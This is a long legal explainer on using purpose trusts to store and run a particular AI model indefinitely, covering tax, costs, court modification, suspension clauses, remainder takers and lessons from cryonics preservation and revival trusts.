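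Putting money into the trust is a taxable gift if Anna gives up control of it during her life. Otherwise the fund is part of her estate when she dies. In 2026 each person can give away or leave a total of $15 million before the 40 per cent federal tax applies, so the $3 million causes no tax unless her gifts and estate together exceed that limit. She still has to report the gift. The yearly allowance of $19,000 for small gifts doesn't apply, because it requires a recipient who can use the gift immediately. She gets no charitable deduction either.

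An American who sets up the trust in Cayman or Guernsey must report transfers to it on a special form, and if the law treats her as the trust's owner, the trust must also file a yearly return. The penalty for not reporting a transfer can reach 35 per cent of the amount. If she gives a foreign trust shares that have risen in value, she may also owe tax on the gain. A small storage trust could easily spend more on these forms than on storing its files.

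### How far $3 million goes

Suppose the trust company invests Anna's $3 million in shares, earns 5 per cent after fees, pays 23.8 per cent tax on all of it and sees inflation of 2.5 per cent. It can spend about $39,300 a year without reducing the fund's real value. After $15,000 for administration, it has $24,300 left, and one H100 at $2.74 an hour costs $24,002 a year. The money would cover running the compressed Model on a single chip, leaving about $300 for the engineer and no reserve for a bad year.

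If the price of computing falls, the trust can afford the engineer and perhaps a second chip. If the price rises or the fund does badly, the trustee may have to switch off the servers to keep enough money for storage and administration, which alone need a fund of about $1.2 million at the same return. Anna's deed should require the trustee to switch off the servers before the fund falls to that amount, in 2027 dollars, and to restart them only when the fund has recovered.

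## Changing, shrinking or ending the trust

Anna's deed already requires the trustee to switch off the servers if the fund falls too far. Over a century, suppliers will close, a licence may end, and a legislature may ban the Model. The trustee can deal with some of these events alone. Others require an agreement or a judge, and a few could end the trust.

### When a supplier closes or a file format dies

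If the company that rents out the Ohio servers closes in 2050, the trust company can move the files to another host without anyone's permission, because the deed requires it to run the Model and doesn't name a supplier. The specimen deed also allows the trustee to use a converted copy if a file format becomes obsolete. A closure is much more serious if the developer runs the Model and the trustee has only a contract for access, because the trustee has no files to move and the purpose becomes impossible.

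The trustee needs a court's help when the deed fixes a detail that no longer works, such as a particular hosting company or a ban on selling the data centre. Under the doctrine of deviation, a judge can let the trustee depart from such a term. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* (2013) gives the usual test. Obeying the term must be impossible or illegal, or must defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose because of circumstances the settlor didn't know about or anticipate. Deviation normally changes only how a trustee carries out the purpose.

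The newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer left a trust that held shares in the company that published the *World* newspapers, and his will forbade the trustees to sell them. The company's losses mounted and its share price fell sharply. In *Pulitzer's Estate* (1931), which Simmons summarises, a New York court allowed a sale anyway. It reasoned that Pulitzer's dominant purpose was to benefit the people named in the trust, not his company.

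A judge would probably let Anna's trustee sell a loss-making data centre on similar grounds, because the building is only a means of running the Model. But if Clara also had a share of the trust, an opponent could cite *Pulitzer's Estate* against keeping the Model, arguing that Anna mainly wanted to support her niece. Anna should state in the deed that keeping the Model is an end in itself.

Sometimes the trustee can avoid changing the deed by asking a court to interpret it. Captain Joseph How, who died in 1870, left a small fund to help poor seamen. His heirs argued that the trust should fail, partly because the fund was too small to carry out its purpose, but they lost. Later, an investment of $3,000 in a friend's leather business grew to more than $300,000, and the trustee could no longer find enough poor seamen of the kind How meant to spend even the income on. The heirs argued that the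 trust had therefore failed. In 1957 Maine's highest court read "seamen" to include the crews of oil tankers and fishing boats, so the trust continued. Simmons concludes that a court may be more willing to interpret a trust than to alter it. If hardly anyone used the Model, Anna's trustee could similarly ask a court to read "researcher" broadly.

### When the purpose becomes unlawful or impossible

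Interpretation won't help if the trustee loses the right to keep the Model. Suppose the licence lets the developer withdraw permission, and in 2060 the developer withdraws it and demands that the trustee delete every copy. The trustee can try to buy a new licence without going to court. If the developer refuses, the trustee can't lawfully carry out any part of Anna's purpose.

If a South Dakota court finds a trust's purpose "impossible, inexpedient, or unlawful", state law says it must redirect the trust to accomplish the settlor's general purposes and intentions "as nearly as can be". This extends *cy pres*, which courts traditionally reserved for charities, to purpose trusts. In a typical charitable example from Simmons, an American abolitionist who died in 1861 left several thousand dollars to turn public opinion against slavery. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, a Massachusetts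 court redirected the remaining money to the education and support of former slaves.

A near equivalent of one particular AI model is harder to find. A judge might choose the developer's next model, or have the trustee preserve Anna's conversations with the old one. The specimen deed forbids the trustee to substitute another model, which is good evidence that Anna wouldn't want the next model. If she would rather end the trust than accept either option, the deed should say so too.

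Delaware's rule applies in fewer situations. Under the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, the Court of Chancery can use *cy pres* if the purpose becomes unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose. An ordinary statute or a cancelled licence doesn't make a purpose unconstitutional, so in those cases the trustee would have to show that the trust no longer served any purpose. That should be possible if the trustee had to delete every copy of the Model. If the law banned only running the Model, the trust would still serve the purpose of storing it, and the court would probably have no power to act.

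When the Delaware rule does apply, the court must modify or end the trust and use the property consistently with the settlor's purposes, however specific they were, rather than return it to her or her heirs. But the deed can override this. If Anna's deed gives everything to David when the purpose fails, the court must follow it and can't substitute another purpose. South Dakota's section contains no such exception, though a court there would still look to the deed for her intentions. In either state, Anna should specify whether David takes the property before or after the court looks for a similar purpose.

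### When the money runs short

In 1617 Sir Francis Bacon considered a gift to Emmanuel College, Cambridge, that was too small to support the six scholars and two fellows it was meant for. Simmons reports that Bacon gave the fellows' money to the scholars. Anna's deed lets the trustee make a similar choice without a judge, and stop running the Model so that it can still be stored.

Strict terms can also leave a trust short of money. Albert Barnes, an American art collector who died in 1951, strictly limited how his foundation could invest. Inflation then eroded its endowment while its buildings aged. Philadelphia's officials wanted the collection as a tourist attraction, and after a series of court cases the collection moved from the suburbs to the city centre. Simmons considers this a needless departure from Barnes's wishes. Anna can reduce the risk of a shortage by letting the trustee choose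 the investments.

Delaware also lets an independent trustee end a trust without court approval if the costs of administration would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. The statute's title refers to small trusts, but the statute sets no maximum size. The trustee must first notify anyone currently entitled to income and anyone who would have a vested right to the property if the trust ended then. In Anna's trust, that is only David, who has thirty days to object but no reason to, because he would receive the money.

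The section doesn't require notice to the enforcer. Ellen could argue that it conflicts with Delaware's rule against eliminating a purpose except by *cy pres* or a modification made with the settlor's consent. That argument seems sound, but she might not learn of the termination until David had spent the money. Anna should use her deed to exclude the section.

### When the fund grows too large

Suppose instead that the trust's shares do well, computing gets cheaper, and by 2060 the fund is worth $12 million in 2027 dollars. David asks a South Dakota court to reduce it. The court may reduce the fund by a reasonable amount if it "substantially exceeds" what the purpose requires, but the court should consider letting the trust run for a reasonable period first. The excess goes to whoever would receive the property if the trust ended, so David would get it.

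Ellen could point out that the section refers to reducing "the property transferred to the trustee", which suggests a power to correct an excessive original gift, not to take away later growth. But the test depends on the size of the fund, so a judge could well apply it to growth too.

The best-known reduction was to the $12 million trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in August 2007, left for her Maltese, Trouble. (Simmons gives the figure as $6 million, but news reports from 2008 agree on $12 million.) On April 30, 2008, Judge Renee Roth reduced the trust to $2 million and gave the other $10 million to Helmsley's charitable foundation. CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million* put the dog's costs at $190,000 a year, including $100,000 for security, $60,000 for the caretaker's fee, $8,000 for grooming and $1,200 for food.

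According to Simmons, the court relied on evidence of these costs and of the dog's life expectancy. The caretaker thought $2 million would last ten years, twice the dog's life expectancy according to The Week's *Gossip*. So the court left a generous margin even after removing five sixths of the fund.

However, the case doesn't show how a judge would rule if an enforcer opposed a reduction. The dog's trustees requested this one, according to The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley's dog* (2008). The reduction also became public alongside a settlement with two disinherited grandchildren who had challenged Helmsley's mental capacity, as ABA Journal's *Judge Cuts $10M from Leona Helmsley's $12M Bequest to Dog* reported.

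A judge couldn't repeat the Helmsley calculation for the Model, because it has no life expectancy. The judge would instead have to decide how large a safety margin a perpetual trust needs. Ellen could show that a fund matching the average expected cost will probably run out at some point, but that would hardly justify keeping $12 million for a model that costs $40,000 a year.

Delaware's courts have less power to reduce a fund. In 1924 Mary Latimer gave $5,000 for the perpetual care of two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the fund had grown to about $500,000, and the trustee had paid for work on the lots only once in the previous ten years, spending $13,070.50. The cemetery was losing money and wanted 3 per cent of the fund each year, about $15,000, for its general upkeep. The trustee, a bank, supported the request.

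The Delaware Court of Chancery refused because the state's *cy pres* statute didn't cover burial trusts. It added that the statute wouldn't have helped the cemetery anyway, because the legislature had not made waste or excessive funding a ground for changing a trust. That second point would protect Anna's fund, though a later court might give it less weight because the decision didn't depend on it.

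An older case about another perpetual trust for family graves, *Security Trust Co. v. Willett* (1953), is less reassuring because the court held that the excess belonged to the dead woman's estate. The outcomes may have differed because the two trusts were worded differently. Latimer had directed her trustee to save surplus income for future repairs, for legal action if anyone tried to take the land, and for moving the bodies if the legal action failed. Anna's deed should get similar help from stating what her savings are for.

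In South Dakota, Anna could also direct everything above a stated amount to a charitable purpose, such as a university's software archive. A court there can't reduce money that a hybrid purpose trust has allocated to beneficiaries or to charitable purposes. The archive's share would not be available for the Model, but David would no longer gain anything by proving that the fund was too large.

### Changes by agreement

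While Anna is alive, changing a Delaware trust is fairly easy if the trustee and the enforcer agree. Under the Delaware Code's *Chapter 33. Administrative Provisions*, the three of them can add any term that a trust created that day could contain. For example, after seeing the first year's bills, Anna might replace continuous running with running on request. A nonjudicial settlement agreement normally can't violate a material purpose of the trust, but it can if Anna is a party to it.

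After her death, the trustee and the enforcer can still make settlement agreements that leave the purpose intact. In 2025 the Delaware General Assembly removed the need for a beneficiary's consent to these agreements, but only when a trust "lacks an identifiable person as beneficiary". David's right to whatever is left may make him such a beneficiary. If so, he could block even a sensible change to the trust or demand money for his consent.

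South Dakota's purpose-trust sections have no similar procedure. The trustee there must rely on its own discretion, a court order or a power written into the deed. Anna could let a trust protector update technical requirements, as long as the deed forbids any change to the purpose.

### When the model is dangerous or unlawful to run

The trustee's duty to Anna's purpose doesn't exempt it from court orders or safety laws. It must switch the Model off if a judge orders it to, even if the deed requires the Model to run for ever. Simmons quotes a rule from the Restatement of Trusts that a term is invalid if carrying it out would involve the trustee in a crime or a tort (a wrong the victim can sue for).

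If the Model gives a visitor dangerously wrong medical advice and she sues, her claim depends on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, as it would if a company ran the Model. Under Delaware law, if she wins, she can recover from the trust fund even when the trustee isn't personally liable. A $2 million judgment would leave $1 million of Anna's original $3 million, which might not cover even storage and administration.

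The trustee pays from its own money only for wilful misconduct. Delaware defines this as malicious conduct, or conduct designed to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage, so recklessness doesn't count. The trustee therefore has less reason to be careful, and an injured visitor has nothing to claim once the fund is empty. The rule on torts wouldn't protect a trustee that disobeyed a court.

Anna can require the trustee to buy liability insurance if it is available. She can also have the trust own a separate company that runs the Model. An injured visitor could then normally claim only against the company's assets, leaving the original files and most of the money in the trust. A court might disregard this separation if the company had far too little money for the risks it took.

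### Suspending inference while keeping the weights

An instruction simply to "run the Model" leaves the trustee in a difficult position when the danger is uncertain. If it switches the Model off too soon, Ellen may sue, and if it waits too long, somebody may get hurt. Anna could add these terms:

> 1. The Trustee shall stop running the Model if the law or a court requires it, or if the Trustee reasonably believes that running the Model creates a serious risk of harm to others.
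>
> 2. During a suspension, the Trustee shall keep the files in Schedule A encrypted and disconnected from any network, if it may lawfully do so.
>
> 3. The Trustee shall send the Enforcer written reasons within seven days. An independent expert shall review the suspension every year.
>
> 4. The Trustee shall restart the Model when the reason for the suspension has ended and the fund can pay for it.
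>
> 5. No suspension, however long, ends the trust or entitles anyone to its property.

The first clause lets the trustee act before a court orders it to. It also gives a lazy trustee an excuse, since almost any capable model can do some harm. The expert's review should keep the trustee from using that excuse for long, provided the expert doesn't depend on the trustee for work. Under another part of the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, a trustee who relies in good faith on a written deed isn't liable to a beneficiary for a resulting breach, so the suspension terms would help protect a cautious trustee.

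Clause 2 keeps a later restart possible. It also means the trustee must suspend the specimen deed's yearly test, unless the law permits a test on an isolated machine. If a government also bans possession of the weights, the trustee must surrender or delete them. Anna could direct the trustee to look first for an institution that may lawfully hold them.

Clause 5 is meant to stop David from arguing after a few years that the purpose has failed. It would work best in a deed that makes storage a separate purpose, because the trustee would still be carrying out that purpose while the servers were off.

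### When nobody uses it

Suppose that by 2110 nobody has asked for the Model in thirty years. In Delaware, a court probably couldn't change the trust for that reason. Latimer's fund still served its purpose although the graves needed very little, and by the same reasoning a trust can serve its purpose by storing files that nobody opens. In South Dakota, David could argue that the purpose had become "inexpedient". The statute doesn't define that word, and a judge might well apply it to paying for an idle server. The argument would be weaker against storage, which costs little.

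Anna can settle this herself by having the trustee reduce the service in stages. If nobody asks for the Model in ten years, the trustee could stop keeping a server available. After fifty years without a request, it could stop testing the Model and only store the files. Anna's specimen deed has no way to end the trust, so she could add a clause that lets it end if the enforcer and an independent engineer both certify that nobody can run the Model at a cost the fund could afford. Before the trust ended, the trustee would have to offer the files to several archives and publish them if the licence allowed it.

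### Who receives what is left

In both states, when the trust ends, its property goes to whoever the deed names. If a South Dakota deed names no one, the property goes to the settlor's heirs. If the trust was created by a specific gift in a will, the property instead goes to whoever the will named to receive the rest of the estate. Under Delaware's default for a trust made during the settlor's life, the property goes to the people who would have inherited if she had died without a will on the day the gap in the deed arose. If the gap arose in 2150, the trustee might have to trace dozens of distant relatives, all of whom would have had a reason to want the trust to fail.

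Naming David avoids the search, but his interests still conflict with the trust's purpose because every dollar the trustee spends on electricity reduces what David or his estate may eventually receive. Simmons notes that the trustee of a purpose trust must balance the purpose against the interests of the remainder takers, the people who receive what is left. David could therefore complain that the servers are too expensive or that the trustee should have switched them off sooner. He may also ask a Delaware court to make the trust pay his legal fees.

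The trustee can limit these complaints by sending David a full report every year. Under the Delaware Code, he generally has one year from a report that adequately discloses the facts to sue over them. If he never receives one, he can have as long as five years after the trust ends. Anna can also include a no-contest clause, under which he loses the remainder if he tries to overturn the trust or vary its terms. Delaware enforces such clauses, but not against someone who substantially wins his case or who only asks a court to interpret the deed.

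A sympathetic remainder taker has less reason to challenge the spending. A software museum that uses the Model in its research would lose that use if the trustee switched the Model off, and would know what to do with the files when the trust ends. But even a sympathetic institution may seek the money if it has a budget deficit. The cemetery that asked for Latimer's money was the one that looked after her family's graves.

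As a further safeguard, Anna can give someone a power to redirect the remainder. If the museum sued to end the trust early, the holder could name another museum instead. The museum would then risk losing the remainder by suing, and nobody could be sure of profiting from the trust's failure. South Dakota doesn't treat someone as a beneficiary merely for holding such a power, so Ellen could hold it while serving as enforcer. The deed should forbid her to choose herself, her estate or her creditors, and should require her to use the power in writing before the trust ends.

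## What trusts for cryonically preserved people show

Like Anna, customers of cryonics want trusts that outlast everyone who cares about their purpose, and lawyers have drafted such trusts for at least twenty years. Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Nobody has been revived so far. The largest American provider, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Scottsdale, Arizona, had 1,424 members with full arrangements and 225 frozen "patients" in December 2023, according to *Rest in Freeze* (Mohammed, 2024). Mohammed searched for an American statute on cryonics and found none, so customers have to protect themselves with contracts, wills and trusts.

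These trusts serve two purposes. A preservation trust pays the provider to keep the body frozen and checks that it does so. A revival trust keeps the person's wealth for them to live on if revival works. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust*, a page about a template revival trust, warns members not to confuse that trust with Alcor's standard one. The standard trust pays for the freezing and keeps nothing for after revival, while the revival trust can't pay for the freezing. Anna's plan is closer to a preservation trust, with a model in place of the body.

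### Who can enforce the freezing contract

The baseball player Ted Williams, who died in 2002, asked in his will to be cremated, but two of his children produced a written request for cryonic preservation with his signature on it. Alcor froze his head and body. Greenleaf Trust's *Cryogenics and Revival Trusts* (2024) recounts that his elder daughter challenged the request and then settled for money from the estate. Mohammed also records later allegations that Alcor mistreated the remains.

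If such allegations were true, it is hard to say who could sue. Simmons discussed this problem in *A Trust for Ted's Head* (2019), which Beyer reviewed in the online journal Jotwell. A provider can mishandle the body, use the wrong procedure, thaw it too early or go bankrupt, perhaps centuries from now. The person who signed the contract is dead, and Simmons doubted that the family, their descendants or the estate could be relied on to enforce it.

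The estate is an especially poor choice. Biostasis' 2013 column *Who speaks for the dead?* points out that an estate exists to collect property and pass it to the heirs, who gain nothing if the provider keeps the body frozen as promised but might receive damages if it doesn't. An executor may have a duty to see that the provider follows the dead person's wishes, but he will die too. If the customer donated the body to the provider, which is generally the safer way to transfer it, the executor has almost no say over it.

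Simmons therefore proposed making a non-charitable purpose trust a party to the contract. The trustee would sign it and could sue if the provider broke it. The trust would have money for inspections and lawsuits, own the body, decide when medicine had advanced far enough to attempt revival, and support the person afterwards. An enforcer would watch the trustee. Simmons judged South Dakota and the Cayman Islands the best places for such a trust, because both had removed the old time limits and the need for a beneficiary, and both let a purpose trust own property.

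Relatives do sometimes sue providers. Mohammed cites a son who fought Alcor in court over his father's frozen head. Providers also sue relatives. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract* describes an Iowa man who had arranged for a company to preserve his head. His brother and sister buried him without telling the company, then asked it to refund its fee. The company won permission in court to dig him up, although by the company's own account the procedure has to start within minutes of death. But relatives can sue only while they are alive, and a provider won't sue over its own neglect, so Simmons's argument is strongest for the period after the last interested relative has died. Anna worries about the same period.

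Anna's trust company already has the right that Simmons wanted, since it signs the contract with the hosting company. Simmons expected the law of the place where the body lies to govern much of the arrangement. Alcor's patients are in Arizona, so a South Dakota trust that owned one of them might have to deal with Arizona law. Anna's trust company has an advantage here because she can keep a copy of the Model in Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

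### Leaving money to a person who is legally dead

A revival trust has an additional problem with the beneficiary principle, because the frozen person it is meant for is legally dead and a dead person can't be a beneficiary. Levenberg (2011), in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, considered how a court might get around this. The rule against perpetuities worried him less, since he thought it was no longer much of an obstacle now that many states had abolished it.

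Levenberg looked to the rules about unborn children. A child can be the sole beneficiary of a trust only after conception, but a court will appoint someone to protect the interest that a child not yet conceived may one day have.

Levenberg wanted courts to treat a frozen person like a conceived child. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple disagreed about what to do with their frozen embryos. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property, but deserved special respect because of their potential for human life. Levenberg argued that a frozen adult has that potential too. He admitted that a court would probably disagree, since nobody had ever revived such a person and judges rarely depart from the ordinary understanding of death.

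Levenberg was more hopeful that a court would treat the revived person like a child not yet conceived. The trust would need another beneficiary in the meantime. An opponent would object that children are born all the time, whereas nobody has been revived from cryonics. Levenberg replied that the opponent has to prove the trust invalid, and that trust law already accepts some unlikely things, such as the traditional presumption that a woman of eighty could have a child. That example doesn't help him much, because courts used the presumption to strike down gifts under the rule against perpetuities, and he needs one that saves them.

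Levenberg also suggested adding a condition to an ordinary family trust that ends the trust and returns the money to the settlor if she is revived. He thought nobody could challenge the condition until she was revived. That seems optimistic in a state that still applies the rule against perpetuities, because as soon as the settlor dies, heirs can challenge a gift to someone who may not appear for 300 years. If the settlor instead keeps the right to the money for herself, the right is vested, but her heirs would normally inherit it.

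Levenberg's last suggestion comes closest to Anna's trust. Many states let people pay for the perpetual care of a grave, and he noted that the Cryonics Institute in Michigan is technically a cemetery. A settlor could therefore leave money to maintain her own freezer as a grave, and the remainder would go to her if she were revived. He guessed that a court might allow $100,000 for this but not $1 billion. Anna can't use this approach because a data centre is not a cemetery.

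### How lawyers write revival trusts

The lawyers who draft these trusts disagree about whether the revived person is the same person who died. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) reports that Mark House, a Scottsdale lawyer who works with Alcor, treats the revived person as somebody new and names that person as the only beneficiary, which avoids having to reverse a death certificate. A trust protector decides whether revival has happened.

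House's approach may be expensive because it could trigger the generation-skipping tax, a federal tax on wealth that passes over a generation, Mother Jones (2024) reports. House offered to ask the tax authorities for guidance, but Alcor was reluctant.

Peggy Hoyt, a Florida lawyer, treats the revived person as the same person who was preserved. She thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries in the meantime, so she often has it pay the client's family or the cryonics provider. John Dedon, a Virginia lawyer who had already drafted several such trusts by 2006, recommended a similar arrangement in which descendants might use the family's beach house or receive payments up to a limit, with a no-contest clause to discourage them from challenging the trust. He also wanted money available for experts to inspect the provider and, if necessary, for a lawsuit against it. He expected a bank to invest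 the fund but not to monitor the client's storage, so he assigned the monitoring to a trust protector, preferably a law firm.

Paying the family makes it harder to argue that the trust has no beneficiary, but it creates a conflict like the one between David and the Model. Relatives who receive a little from a growing fund will often want the rest. According to *Bootstrap Personhood*, another 2013 column from Biostasis, the conventional advice is to name the cryonics organisation instead, because it is much less likely to try to end the trust. The organisation then has a financial interest in the trust that is supposed to monitor it.

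The business is small. By July 2024, House had worked with about 100 cryonics clients. Bloomberg Government estimated that month that about 5,500 people were planning to be frozen and about 500 already had been. In 2017, in *Estate Planning Beyond the Grave…And Back*, House estimated 5,000 members across all providers, with double-digit growth every year. The two estimates may not count the same people, but together they suggest growth much slower than that.

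House asks clients to put at least $500,000 into a trust so that fees don't use it up. Alcor sets the same minimum for its model trust and offers a pooled trust from $25,000. Steve LeBel, a retired hospital executive, planned to put in only $100,000. If a trust company charged him the $8,000 a year assumed for Anna, and the fund earned 2.5 per cent after inflation, his money would last about fifteen years. With no yearly fee, it would grow to about $14 million in 200 years. A revival trust can grow like this because it has nothing to buy until the person is revived, whereas Anna's trust has to spend most of its return every year.

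LeBel didn't trust a bank to last and was trying to persuade the Cryonics Institute to act as trustee. House was working with Alcor on committees that would replace a client's first trust protector when that person died. New members would join after a set number of years. These committees are much like the one Anna needs for her enforcer, but no one will know for decades whether they work.

No court is known to have ruled on whether a revival trust or a cryonics purpose trust is valid, and Mother Jones reported in early 2024 that cryonics trusts were still untested. House has drafted 100 of them, which shows that clients will pay for them but not that a judge would enforce one against a determined heir. George Bearup, an adviser at Greenleaf Trust, told Bloomberg Government that he would "probably run the other direction" if asked to draft one.

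### The Chatsworth thawings

Cryonics has a longer record of how storage was funded than of how trust law applied to it. Perry (1992), in a history he updated in 2014, counted seventeen documented freezings up to 1973. All but one failed, usually because relatives who had agreed to pay for storage stopped paying.

The worst failures were in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California kept frozen bodies in an underground cemetery vault. In May 1970 he lowered a capsule holding four people into the vault. Nelson later stated in a court document that their relatives were no longer paying and that he had maintained the capsule for another year and a half. Perry concludes that he then quietly let the four thaw. A second capsule, holding three people, ran out of liquid nitrogen around 1974, and nobody noticed for a long time. Nelson gave up on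 the last two people, one of them a six-year-old boy, in 1979.

The children of Clara Dostal started the lawsuit that followed. Nelson had never stored their mother, and they had paid to keep her on dry ice while they waited for him to take her. Relatives of some of the people in the vault joined the case. The court found that Nelson had committed fraud and ordered him and the mortician who had helped him to pay nearly a million dollars. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000, and Nelson negotiated his way out of paying damages. No award could have restored the bodies, so an enforcer who inspected the vault in 1971 would have helped more than the judgment did.

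Money alone would not have prevented every failure. In New Jersey, Nicholas DeBlasio looked after his wife's capsule himself. The capsule had no gauge for the liquid nitrogen, he checked it only every seven weeks, and ice on the lid made it hard to open. After it had failed several times, he had to bury her in 1980. A trust for a model could similarly pay every bill for years without testing the backups.

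The one success among people frozen up to 1973 was James Bedford, who was frozen in January 1967. His son moved him from place to place for about two decades before giving him to Alcor, which still has him. Perry thinks such devotion is rare among relatives. He concludes that frozen people are safest when those who care for them and fund their care have also signed up to be frozen.

### Alcor's pooled fund

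Alcor no longer relies on instalments from relatives. It requires full payment soon after death, usually from life insurance, and puts a large part into a common fund whose investment income pays for everyone's storage. By late 1991, the fund held nearly $1 million in Alcor's ordinary accounts. Anyone who sued Alcor might have taken it, and the directors might have been tempted to spend it in a bad year. Alcor says it spent almost eight years setting up a separate trust, and that for nearly four of them lawyers mostly explained the difficulties. The trust has been irrevocable since 1999. In 2018 Alcor moved more than $12 million from it to a second trust for better protection from lawsuits.

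The frozen patients do not legally exist, so Alcor made itself the beneficiary of the first trust. The trust has five unpaid trustees, all of whom must have arranged their own preservation with Alcor. Three of them must normally have a relative or partner already frozen there.

The investment account grew from about $1.4 million in January 2009 to $18.9 million at the end of 2021, partly because new patients' funding kept adding to it. It fell to $16.4 million in 2022, or roughly $73,000 for each of the 225 patients Alcor had a year later. However, pooling the money also means that all patients share the losses. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* predicted that seven of the nine people it expected to freeze in 2011 would be underfunded by a total of $380,000, and warned that this would hurt the fund.

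A more serious weakness for anyone copying this design is that Alcor has too many roles. It created the trust, and its board appoints the trustees. It bills the trust for looking after the patients, and as beneficiary it can enforce the trust. If Alcor neglected a body, the trustees with frozen relatives might object, but it isn't clear that anyone independent could sue. Simmons's separate trust would provide someone independent who could.

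If Anna shares a trust with other settlors to save on fees, she can combine the two designs. Every settlor would pay in full at the start, and the enforcer would have no connection to the hosting company. The enforcer's committee could include people whose own models, or whose parents' models, depend on the same fund. They would have a reason to inspect the files, unlike Frank, who thinks the whole thing is silly.

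### What a model and a frozen body have in common

Both kinds of trust depend on an organisation surviving. *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last* (2026) calls this dependence a more serious argument against cryonics than most, and uses a century as its planning horizon. By 2026 Alcor had lasted 54 years and the Cryonics Institute 50, which is good evidence that such an organisation can survive its founders' generation but not much evidence about the next century. According to the essay, 70 of the 85 institutions more than 500 years old are universities. That is a reason for Anna to give her university archive a role, though the list leaves out the many universities that closed.

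Choosing successors is also a problem for both. Alcor's directors choose their own replacements, while members elect the Cryonics Institute's board. According to the essay, a self-selected board can go wrong permanently, and outsiders could capture an elected one, since only about 15 per cent of the Institute's members vote. The essay recommends a mixture, such as four self-selected directors and three elected ones. Anna's committee could work the same way, with most members choosing their successors and the archives that use the Model filling the other seats.

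A cryonics provider intends to keep its patients indefinitely, but a developer that sells access to a model does not promise to keep the model indefinitely.

### Why a model is easier to preserve

If Anna's trustee holds the files, its biggest advantage is that it can copy them. A frozen person has only one brain, and a single failure of the capsule can destroy it. Biostasis warns that "in cryonics there are no do-overs". A trustee with three copies of a model can lose two and replace them from the third by the end of the day.

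Copying also reduces legal risk. *Options for Safe, Secure and Legal Asset Preservation for Post-Resuscitation Access* advises cryonics clients to divide their money among trusts in perhaps three jurisdictions, in case one changes its law. Only one of those trusts could hold the body, but Anna could give a complete copy of the Model to each of two trusts, one in South Dakota and one in Delaware, if the licence allows it. She would pay for two sets of trustees and enforcers, but if a court struck down one trust, the other would continue.

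An enforcer can also find out whether a model is intact. Ellen can compare hashes and start the Model. The enforcer of a trust for a frozen brain can check the temperature and the records, but can't prove that the brain still holds the person's memories, because nobody knows how to revive it. Ellen's job is therefore much easier than the one Simmons's enforcer would have, and a dishonest provider would find it harder to deceive her.

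The Model can be useful now, whereas a frozen person can do nothing for the living while preserved. Clara can talk to the Model and a historian can study it, so people other than the enforcer may notice when it stops. But users get bored. A cryonics member who pays for somebody else's storage expects to need the same service, which may be a more durable motive than enjoying a chatbot.

Storage is the large expense for a preserved body until somebody attempts a revival, whose cost nobody can estimate. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* gives Alcor's minimum price as $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head. Storing Anna's Model for ever costs only about $20,000 before professional fees, and the large expense is running it. The Cryonics Society describes ordinary liquid-nitrogen storage as crude but "extraordinarily passive and robust". A running server is neither passive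 nor robust, but a trustee who is short of money can switch it off for a year, whereas a body must be kept cold continuously.

The disadvantage of Anna's detailed bills is that David can use them to calculate what the Model needs and ask for the rest of the fund. Greenleaf Trust asks whether a judge could reduce a revival trust's fund because it is too large. A judge would have trouble naming a figure in that case, because no one knows what a revived person will need.

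A revival trust is also meant to end. If revival works, the revived person can claim the money, sue the trustee and spend everything. Anna's trust has no equivalent endpoint, because the Model can't take over from the enforcer. She could add a sentence making the Model a beneficiary if the law ever recognises it as a person, but she should keep the purpose as the trust's main basis.

### Mind files and revival clauses

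Some clients want to return as software. Their plans depend on a "mind file", a large collection of records about a person that a future program might use to reconstruct them. By 2018, according to Greenleaf Trust, more than 56,000 people had signed up with the Terasem Movement Foundation, which lets them upload photographs, videos and documents and build a simple avatar. Hugh Magill, formerly of the Northern Trust Company, told Mother Jones about a trust meant to protect the settlor's "bionic analog version", an artificial person with a digital copy of the settlor's mind.

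While the client waits, a mind file is easier to preserve than a body. It is much like Anna's Model, in that the trustee stores copies and checks them. Deciding whether the client has come back is harder. Hoyt makes her clients define revival for themselves. Some insist on being the same person with all their memories. Some would accept a clone, which would share their genes but none of their memories, and others don't mind lacking a body if a computer runs their mind.

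A clause for a client who would accept a digital copy might read:

> 1. I am revived when the Protector and two independent experts certify that a human being, or a program made from my preserved brain, has my memories and can manage its own affairs.
>
> 2. A program made only from my letters, recordings and other records does not count.
>
> 3. If several candidates qualify within a year of the first, the Trustee shall divide the property equally among them.
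>
> 4. If the law does not allow a candidate to own property, the Trustee shall use its share to keep it running and to meet its reasonable requests.

Clause 2 excludes mind files of the kind Terasem collects, so a client who believes in them would delete the clause. She would then need a much better test, because a chatbot trained on her letters could describe her childhood convincingly without being her in any sense she cared about. The protector could ask about events she had never recorded, but even a faithful reconstruction would fail that test, because a mind file can't contain those events.

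Clause 3 is necessary because software can be copied. Without it, whoever controlled the first successful program could start a hundred copies and claim a share for each. The one-year limit still leaves time for that, so the client might prefer to pay only the first candidate, or to make all copies of one program share a single portion.

Clause 4 deals with a problem raised in *Bootstrap Personhood*. An uploaded person might not count as a legal person, and so couldn't own the money the trustee was holding. The column proposes that the client form a company before death and give its shares to an independent organisation. If the client returned as a program without legal rights, the organisation would run the company on the program's instructions, and the company could own property and sue. The author conceded that writing the same control into the trust might be simpler.

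Under clause 4, the revival trust would become a trust for running software, much like Anna's. The program could make requests, but only the enforcer could take the trustee to court. The enforcer would also need to check that nobody had altered the program to change its requests.

Anna should consider mind files even if she doesn't want to return. If the Model is her companion, its memory may hold eleven years of her conversations, which would be very useful for imitating her. Her deed should say whether the trustee may let anyone use the conversations to do so.

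## Whether the law should allow these trusts, and what they do for an AI system

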